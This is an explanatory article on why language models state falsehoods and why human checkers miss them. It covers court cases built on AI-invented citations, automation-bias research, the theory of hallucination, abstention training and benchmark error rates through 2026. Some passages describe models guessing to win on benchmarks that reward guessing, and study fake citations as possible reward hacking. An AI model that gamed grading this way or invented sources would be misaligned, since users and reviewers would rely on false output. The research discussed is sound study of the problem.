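# Overreliance on language model output and human verification of errors

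## What overreliance, hallucination and verification mean

Overreliance on a language model means accepting its incorrect output or giving it work it should not do. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text on almost any subject, and lawyers, doctors, programmers and students now use that text in their work. Some of this text is false, and whether it does harm depends partly on the model and partly on the people who read it before someone acts on it.

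Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, describes how one such statement reached Delaware's Court of Chancery. In a dispute over legal fees, the plaintiffs' counsel used an AI tool to revise a brief, which they filed on January 22, 2026. One sentence in the brief cited an earlier judgment, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) almost always have a financial stake in line with the body they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that principle.

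Nobody on the plaintiffs' side caught the sentence. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer who signed the brief had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed it without personally verifying the authorities. The opposing lawyers, who had a reason to check, told the court within five days that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented law. The plaintiffs' counsel admitted the next day that they had not verified the citations, and filed a corrected brief. It removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements, including the *Perconti* sentence.

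### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. It may contradict the facts, as the *Perconti* sentence did, or the material the user supplied. Will quotes a broader definition, originally from IBM, that also includes nonsensical output. The plausible cases matter more to anyone checking a text, since readers notice nonsense easily.

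Both kinds appeared in a single brief in New Mexico. Stephen Aarons, a defense lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and presumed that it would produce "a bulletproof summary", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist and false testimony attributed to three other people. It also misstated two decisions by the court hearing the appeal. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) gives the list from the court's order.

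The two kinds need different checks. Anyone could have found the invented witnesses by searching the trial record for their names. To catch a misstated precedent, somebody has to read the decision itself. A summary can also match its source and still be false if the source is wrong. Aarons supplied a computer-generated transcript, so even a summary that matched it completely might have misreported what the witnesses said.

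### Overreliance and its opposite

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance by what a person does rather than what the person feels. A programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole in it has overrelied, whatever the programmer thinks of the tool. Trust makes people more willing to rely on a system, and so do deadlines and heavy workloads.

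The two lawyers illustrate the difference. Aarons told Reuters that he had not understood how far AI could hallucinate. This is over-trust, the belief that a model errs less often than it does. Over-trust does not explain the Delaware lawyer's mistake well. Brinsa writes that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led internal training on the subject. He presumably already knew that such tools produce false citations, but he still filed without looking at the authorities.

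Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it, may account for some of this behaviour. Much of the early research on it concerned aircraft cockpits. In one study, pilots received a false automated alert calling for an engine shutdown. All of them shut the engine down, although they insisted in an interview that they would not do so and would only have reduced its power to idle.

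Researchers call that an error of commission, because the person follows a wrong instruction. In an error of omission, the automation misses a problem and the person monitoring it does too. Someone reading a model's draft can make either error, by adopting a false sentence or by failing to notice that the model left out a precedent that defeats the argument. Automation bias is still loosely defined, and observers have difficulty distinguishing it from ordinary haste.

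It is hard to say how common overreliance is in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, by whether people had relied on a system without adequate checking. The yearly number of such incidents rose as AI use spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents over the decade to 2025. But because the database holds only reported failures, it is a poor guide to those that went unnoticed or unreported.

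The opposite mistake is underreliance, which means rejecting correct output. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". They blamed much disuse on false alarms.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

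Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that operators often rely on automation both too much and too little. Any attempt to make users more suspicious therefore has to account for the good output they reject as well as the errors they catch. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output, which requires some way to tell them apart.

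### Verification and the escape rate

Verification means testing an output against evidence independent of the model that produced it. Rereading a draft for sense or asking the same model whether it is sure does not count, because neither brings in outside evidence. Verification also depends on what the reader tests. A search in a legal database would have confirmed that *Perconti* exists, but only reading the decision could have exposed the false sentence. Will therefore ordered the Delaware lawyer to explain whether attorneys had verified the cited text, and whether he had personally reviewed the underlying opinions before he filed the correction.

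English prosecutors made a similar mistake in 2026 when they cited two fake cases in written submissions for an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) quotes Mr Justice Sweeting as saying that generative AI may have been the immediate source of the error, but "the operative cause was human error in the failure to verify".

Having more readers does not guarantee that anyone verifies a document. In *Payne v. State*, a murder appeal in Georgia, Justice Land (2026) describes a prosecutor's brief that cited non-existent cases. The same prosecutor then largely prepared the trial court's order ruling against the defendant, which also cited non-existent cases. Wherever the citations came from, the trial court apparently did not look them up.

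A simple formula connects the model's errors with the checker's work. Let q be the error rate, the share of a model's outputs that contain an error that matters, before anyone checks them. Let s be the detection rate, the share of those faulty outputs that a checker notices. If the checker repairs every error found, the share of all outputs that still contain an error afterwards is

escape rate = q(1 − s)

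If a model is wrong 10% of the time, 100 of every 1,000 drafts are faulty. A checker who catches 80% of the faulty drafts lets 20 through, so the escape rate is 2%. A better model that is wrong 2% of the time produces only 20 faulty drafts per 1,000, but if nobody checks them, all 20 get through and the escape rate is again 2%.

The finished work is equally accurate under both arrangements. The better model has saved the checker's time, which may be valuable, but it has not reduced the number of errors that escape. If the checker had kept catching 80% of errors, the escape rate would have fallen to 0.4%. If the checker caught half, it would be 1%. The benefit of a better model therefore depends on how s changes, which experiments on error-catching can measure, and on how much checking is still worth doing once errors are rare.

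The formula simplifies what happens in practice. In Delaware, the opposing lawyers found the errors, but some of the errors remained after the correction. A draft with three errors is still faulty after a reader finds one of them, and a careless checker can turn a true statement into a false one. The escape rate also doesn't measure harm. The judge said the fake English citations had no impact on the court's judgment, but invented testimony about a gunman's clothes, in an appeal against a life sentence, might have had a large one.

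### From control rooms to language models

Concern about relying on people to check machines is older than language models. It grew out of research on cockpits and industrial control rooms, where computers had taken over routine control and people supervised. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this division of labour leaves people with the work they do worst. Designers automate what they know how to automate, and operators are left to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

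Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen the system run well for a long time will not monitor it effectively. Bainbridge thought that making the operator keep a log would not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

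Checking the computer's decisions would be difficult even if the operator's attention never flagged. The owners of a plant install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then ask the operator to judge whether it is making them correctly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Taking over from the computer is also hard, because manual skills and working knowledge fade without use. The paper's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

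Bainbridge was writing about process plants, and not all of the argument applies to language models. A lawyer checking a draft does not have to monitor it in real time and can spend an hour reading the judgment, so the half-hour limit does not apply directly. The lawyer often has an independent source to check against, too, which makes the task more feasible than second-guessing a control computer. But a long record of reliable output still seems to affect the person who is supposed to check it.

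The paper's rule that automatic systems "should fail obviously" is also relevant to language models. Bainbridge worried that an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until the process is beyond control. A control system has a narrow job, though, and its designers can display the target values next to the actual ones. Language models are used for open-ended tasks, many of which have no single right answer, and their output may be partly correct.

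Ibrahim and colleagues describe several features of language models that make errors harder to see:

- The prose is just as fluent, and often just as confident, when the content is false.
- Citations and an orderly structure give the text the look of expert work.
- Models tend to agree with their users, so a false statement may be one that the reader already wanted to believe.
- Good performance across many subjects can create an impression of competence in all of them.

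They also judged in 2025 that models could not reliably express the uncertainty that might prompt a reader to check. The *Perconti* sentence looked like any other in a legal brief. It named a real case and attached a believable principle to it.

It helps to separate three questions. The first is how often the model errs, q, which depends largely on the people who build the model and on the task. The second is whether anyone notices, s, which depends on the readers and on the time and sources they have. The third is what can go wrong even when the output is correct. Brinsa reports that a US Justice Department attorney uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, including two under a protective order and records with employees' medical information. This would have been a breach even if every answer from the platform had been accurate. Responsibility does not depend on accuracy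 alone either. A lawyer who signs a brief in the Court of Chancery certifies that a reasonable inquiry came first, a duty that applies even if every citation turns out to be sound. Will held that counsel cannot discharge this duty by relying on a paralegal or an AI program.

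## Why language models state falsehoods

A language model can produce false statements even if every sentence it learned from was true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this through the two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust this base model so that it follows instructions and gives useful answers. The paper argues that pretraining causes the model to make some false statements, and that post-training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

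"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author of the paper, and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### From generating text to judging it

A model can avoid all false statements by always saying "I don't know" or by reciting only true sentences from its training text. Any proof that base models err must therefore use the fact that they are pretrained to reproduce the whole range of their training text with roughly the right frequencies.

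Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half are true ones from the training distribution, and half come at random from all the plausible false ones. The task is to sort them. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above a threshold, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. A model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods, and the paper's bound says how many:

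err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model generates a false statement.
- err_iiv is the share of the half-and-half pile that the model sorts wrongly.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false plausible statements. The ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements above the threshold, which is 1/|E|. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability in the training distribution.

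In the proof, each false statement above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E| and adds that probability to err. True statements below the threshold add to err indirectly. The model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does, apart from the gap δ. True statements there can take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each gets no more than 1/|E|, and the rest falls on false statements. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the pile.

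Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much probability to everything above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its fit to the text, and training normally makes improvements that simple.

### Birthdays and facts seen once

The bound is most restrictive when no pattern connects the facts. A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares sorting photographs of pets into cats and dogs with sorting them by the pet's birthday. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm, however sophisticated, can learn to sort the photographs by birthday, because birthdays are essentially random.

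A birthday in a fixed format has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The paper calls this share, 20%, the singleton rate. A model might well memorise those 20 million dates, but their share still matters because, by an estimate Alan Turing devised, the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. About a fifth of further birthday questions from the same distribution will therefore concern people missing from the training text.

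For those people the model can only guess, and a guess is wrong 364 times in 365. A calibrated base model will still name dates about as often as the training text does. The singleton rate therefore sets a floor for its errors, less some allowances. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements. With N at 100 million, the two middle terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the floor is 18% minus δ. With only a million statements the allowance for sampling would be nearly 12 points and the floor would drop to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20% is achievable in the large example, so the floor is close to the best that calibration permits.

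Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Their version did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". Both versions assume the training data has no errors, but real text contains mistakes, which could raise the model's error rate.

The theorem concerns base models and gives no figure for any product on sale, and chatbots have also gone through post-training. Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The theorem does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the system has a large δ, as "I don't know" is far more common in its output than in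 the training text.

Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can answer every possible input correctly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that, if they are right, the practical aim is to manage and disclose hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues accept that there are questions no computer can answer, but they argue that a model can decline those questions.

### Why grading rewards guesses

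Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, and in the second half of the paper Kalai and colleagues examine why it often does not. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rank "I don't know" below a flawed answer.

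OpenAI's post shows the effect with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

The proposed remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the price in the question. The instructions name a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score of an answer is

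p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points. (The 2025 text prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and it should answer. At this price o4-mini's SimpleQA results would come to −201 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini's to −56. Both models would have done better to say nothing, though neither took the test under those rules.

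The American SAT once penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the others reward guessing. They also propose stating in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. The model can then adapt to that threshold, and people don't have to agree on a single correct penalty.

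The evidence on whether rewards for guessing cause hallucinations is mixed. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open base models with post-trained versions of the same models on 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in most of the base models. Naboulsi also built a scoring model whose scores were based only on the surface features of citations, not on whether they existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, and it rewarded the number of citations.

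This roughly fits the incentive account, but there is a more mundane explanation. Post-trained models follow instructions, so they supply sources when asked. The results also contradicted Naboulsi's prediction, made before the study, that the increase would be largest where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the rate of invented citations changes with it.

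### Can a model tell when to abstain?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account and blame the transformer, the standard design for language models. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns of words. It has no way to withhold an answer and no internal record of what it has learned, so it produces plausible falsehoods where its training data is thin. Better grading, they say, might change how often a model guesses but could not give it a way to detect when it should stop. They propose a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail. They report that it stopped every false answer in their tests, though such a program can only confirm facts that somebody has put into the store.

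Some of this is hard to reconcile with what models do. The gpt-5-thinking-mini results show that a model can decline to answer half the questions on a test, and the theorem about base models applies to any design, not only transformers. Ackermann and Emanuilov would say that "I don't know" is just another string of words the model has learned to produce. That may be so, but users need the model to produce it at the right moments, which depends on whether anything inside the model tracks those moments.

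In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten fairly small models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones included open questions with no definite answer and questions about passages that lacked the relevant fact. Just before each model produced its first word, the researchers compared its score for the likeliest opening of an answer with its score for the likeliest opening of an abstention. The higher score matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. The difference between the scores also separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

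Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers of the network. Those that push towards abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the accumulated push towards answering. Amplifying the abstention components cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that read the same components did better, choosing correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the models did on their own. Needless refusals fell to 12.7%.

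So these models held usable information that their answers did not reflect, which counts against the claim that they have no such information. But the study covers only unanswerable questions. Giving a wrong birthday for a real person is a different failure, and it is harder to detect from the model's internal state because the model may be confident in the wrong answer.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) addresses that harder case, pointing out that a model can be perfectly calibrated even if it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model might give every answer 60% confidence and be right 60% of the time. If it withheld answers below 75% confidence, it would withhold all of them, including the 60% that were correct.

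In a more realistic simulation, a well-calibrated model had an error rate of 25%. Reducing that to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant losing 52% of the correct ones. The loss depends on how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this as the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The simulated model scored 0.71, and published results on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85 the loss would be about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

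Yona and colleagues prefer that models give uncertain answers and say how uncertain each one is. This keeps the correct answers that abstaining would lose, but it relies on users to act on the warning, and the researchers acknowledge the objection that users prefer decisive answers. The argument does not refute OpenAI's claim that hallucinations are avoidable in principle, but avoiding them by abstention alone seems likely to withhold many correct answers.

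### Training models to abstain

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned an amount that the researchers varied. When "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, answering gave a higher expected score only if the chance of being right exceeded 65%.

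Under that reward, the larger model, Qwen-3-4B, cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, and it abstained on 41.0% of questions. About 82% of the answers it still gave were correct, up from 67.5%, but training had removed almost as many right answers as wrong ones. The smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, started out right less than half the time and, under the same reward, abstained on every question. This scored better than answering everything, and it is what one would expect from a model that cannot distinguish its better answers from its worse ones.

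On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never answered "I don't know", so the training had almost no such answers to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on exam answers, a random 30% of which they had replaced with "I don't know". Its wrong answers on the maths problems then fell from about 50% to 26%, and its right answers from about 50% to 35%. The test sets had only around 100 questions, so all these figures are rough.

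A different approach leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second component to decide which answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches with Qwen3-14B and compared them with a filter based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the filter let through answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The trained selector let through 30.9%, and 14.5% were wrong. Adjusting a threshold could not have improved both figures. The selector also ranked right answers above wrong ones more often, scoring 0.85 against the filter's 0.78 on the measure that Yona and colleagues use.

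The gain did not carry over well to NQ-Open, a second set of questions. The selector, which Terven and colleagues had tuned only on TriviaQA, released answers to just 9.5% of the questions, and 43.0% of those answers were wrong, so it scored worse than a system that never answers. Retraining the answering model gave no consistent improvement across three runs. The automatic grading was also too strict. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that it had marked wrong were correct. Correcting those grades did not overturn the TriviaQA result.

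### Matching remedies to causes

Abstention suits some errors much better than others. Kalai and colleagues list several causes besides missing facts, and they call for different treatment.

| Cause of the error | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is rare or absent in the training text | An obscure person's birthday | More knowledge, retrieval, or abstention |
| The model is badly suited to the task | Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | A better model |
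| The training text is wrong | A popular misconception | Better data, post-training |
| Nobody can feasibly compute the answer | Decrypting a message without the key | Abstention |
| Grading rewards guesses | A made-up date in place of "I don't know" | Penalties for wrong answers |
| A supplied document lacks the answer or contradicts another | A real judgment cited for something it does not contain | Abstention, or a check against the document |

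The letter-counting case shows how a better model can make fewer errors without more factual knowledge. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and gave the correct count of one. Counting letters is difficult partly because models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of single letters.

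Yona and colleagues argue that models without search tools have improved on plain factual questions mainly because they encode more facts, and much less because they have become better at detecting which facts they lack. If so, the remaining errors will tend to concern obscure matters, which the reader is also unlikely to know about.

### Retrieval and errors of reading

Retrieval gives a model documents to work from, through a web search or a fixed collection such as a database of case law. The model can then look up a fact it never learned, such as a person's birthday, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations. But the answer now also depends on the search finding the right document and the model correctly reporting what it says.

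When either step fails, the error is one of reading instead of memory. A model working from memory may cite a case that does not exist, while a model with a case-law database can cite a real case, with the correct name and date, that does not support the claim. The *Perconti* sentence in the Delaware brief was an error of this second kind. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of commercial legal research tools at 17% to 33%, although these tools search a database before they answer.

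Giving a model a search tool does not remove its incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing. The model also has to determine when its own knowledge is enough and which source to rely on when two disagree. Yona and colleagues warn that a low error rate may reflect a good search engine, in which case the model's weakness will show when the search fails.

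*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested some of these situations on three older OpenAI models, with ten questions of each type. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o-mini gave an answer all ten times, although the correct response was to abstain. When the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, the model answered three times out of ten. An instruction to abstain if the evidence was insufficient removed both kinds of error, but the model then refused one of the ten answerable questions.

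Hintsanen also tried an automatic gate that blocked weakly supported answers. It asked the model the same question several times, rephrased it, and measured how many words of the answer came from the supplied text. On ten questions with contradictory sources, the gate let through seven answers it should have blocked, though ten questions are too few for a reliable rate. The model had picked one source and consistently repeated its claim in words from the document, so the answer looked well supported. Agreement between repeated answers shows that a model is consistent, and overlapping words show that it used a source, but neither shows that the sources, taken together, support the claim.

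A person checking the output faces the same problem. As with *Perconti*, they have to read the source as well as confirm that it exists. Retrieval can therefore lower the error rate q but make the remaining errors slower to find.

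## How far error rates have fallen

Language models give far fewer wrong answers to factual questions than they did in late 2025. The size of the drop depends on the task and on the denominator used to calculate the error rate. On one widely cited test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of all questions wrong, but its "hallucination rate" is about 57% because that rate divides the wrong answers by only some of the questions.

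### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, introduced the test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent drafted 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The agent revised or discarded ambiguous questions, and the team tried the questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard. Every answer is short and exact, such as a date, a name or a number.

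The model answers from memory, without search or other tools. It is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain as not attempted.

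Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither earns nor costs anything.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which includes partly correct answers and abstentions.

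If A is the accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then

wrong answers as a share of all questions = H(1 − A)

net score = 100 × (A − H(1 − A))

The wrong-answer rate, H(1 − A), corresponds to the error rate q. The hallucination rate describes only what a model does when it lacks the right answer.

People easily confuse the hallucination rate with the share of all questions answered incorrectly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines hallucination on this test as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142%. The 88% actually applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered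 about 40% of all questions incorrectly. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives roughly the net score of 13 that the article also reports.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 20 wrong, but the rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%.

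### From November 2025 to December 2026

When Artificial Analysis launched its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (2025), only three of the 36 models had more right answers than wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with a net score of 4.8, while a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth.

Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The earlier net score of 4.8 came from a different question set, because the firm replaced the original 6,000 questions with 3,000 in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 leaves out the 600 questions that the firm had published, as well as questions that models had come to answer too reliably for the results to be informative. It also adds new questions and corrects ambiguous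 or faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the improvement, but the scores can't be converted exactly.

Scores on the original version of the test give a cleaner comparison over a shorter period. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with a net score of 33. By about September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. The leading score was then about 39 points higher than the best score ten months earlier.

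The table splits 100 questions by outcome for five models. Some entries are calculated from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate, so they may be off by about a point, and the rates may be off by more.

| Model | Date and version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025, v1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
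| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025, v1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Spring 2026, v1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sept 2026, v1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Dec 2026, v1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, wrong answers from OpenAI's models fell by a quarter, but the hallucination rate rose. GPT-5.5 knew much more than GPT-5, but it guessed at nearly everything it did not know. Similarly, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had, although it gives far fewer wrong answers on a set of questions with the easiest removed.

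Fable 5.2 answers 79 questions in 100 correctly. Its net score of 67 means that it gets 79 − 67 = 12 wrong. It therefore gives wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions it doesn't answer correctly, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Someone who receives a definite answer from Fable might care more about how often such answers are wrong. Of the 91 answers that are plainly right or plainly wrong, 12 are wrong, or about 13%. The same calculation gives 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

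The AA-Omniscience figures for Fable 5.2 may include answers from a second model, because Artificial Analysis lists it with a "default fallback". *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, explains that in an earlier version, Anthropic's safety policies cause Fable to refuse some test questions, and the fallback passes these to another Claude model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback and 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

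### Knowing more and guessing less

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the December board. When it doesn't give the right answer, it almost always gives a partly correct answer or declines to give one. But its accuracy must be lower than Fable's. Its net score is at most 64, the score of the third-placed entry, and with a hallucination rate of 4% this limits its accuracy to about 66%.

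Out of 100 questions, Carbon gives at most 66 right answers and between 1 and 4 wrong ones. It gives no full answer to about a third or more. Fable gives at least 13 more right answers than Carbon and at least 8 more wrong ones.

Whether Fable or Carbon is preferable depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Fable has the higher net score, which treats a wrong answer as being as bad as a right one is good. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' proposed scheme. If Carbon's accuracy is as high as 66%, it becomes the better choice once a wrong answer is about 1.2 times as bad as a right one is good. If its accuracy is only 50%, that ratio has to reach about 2.9. A lawyer looking for a precedent would probably set the ratio much higher than that for an undetected false one, while someone collecting ideas to look up later might set it lower.

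A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on the December list at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B, also very small, led the earlier board at 1%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates at the launch, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems with search tools, because a model that detects when it lacks an answer can pass the question on.

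OpenAI's newest models are closer to Fable than to Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra was second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. The December leaderboard lists three settings of Fable at 77% to 79% accuracy, so Astra's accuracy is at most about 77%, and at least 13% of its answers must be wrong. Like Fable, Astra is highly accurate, but it guesses more often than not when it lacks the correct answer.

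The change at Google is more striking. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to selected users in September, also has a hallucination rate of 4%. Less than a year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 88%. The new question set seems unlikely to account for a difference that large. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's rise in the firm's overall ranking partly to fewer hallucinations.

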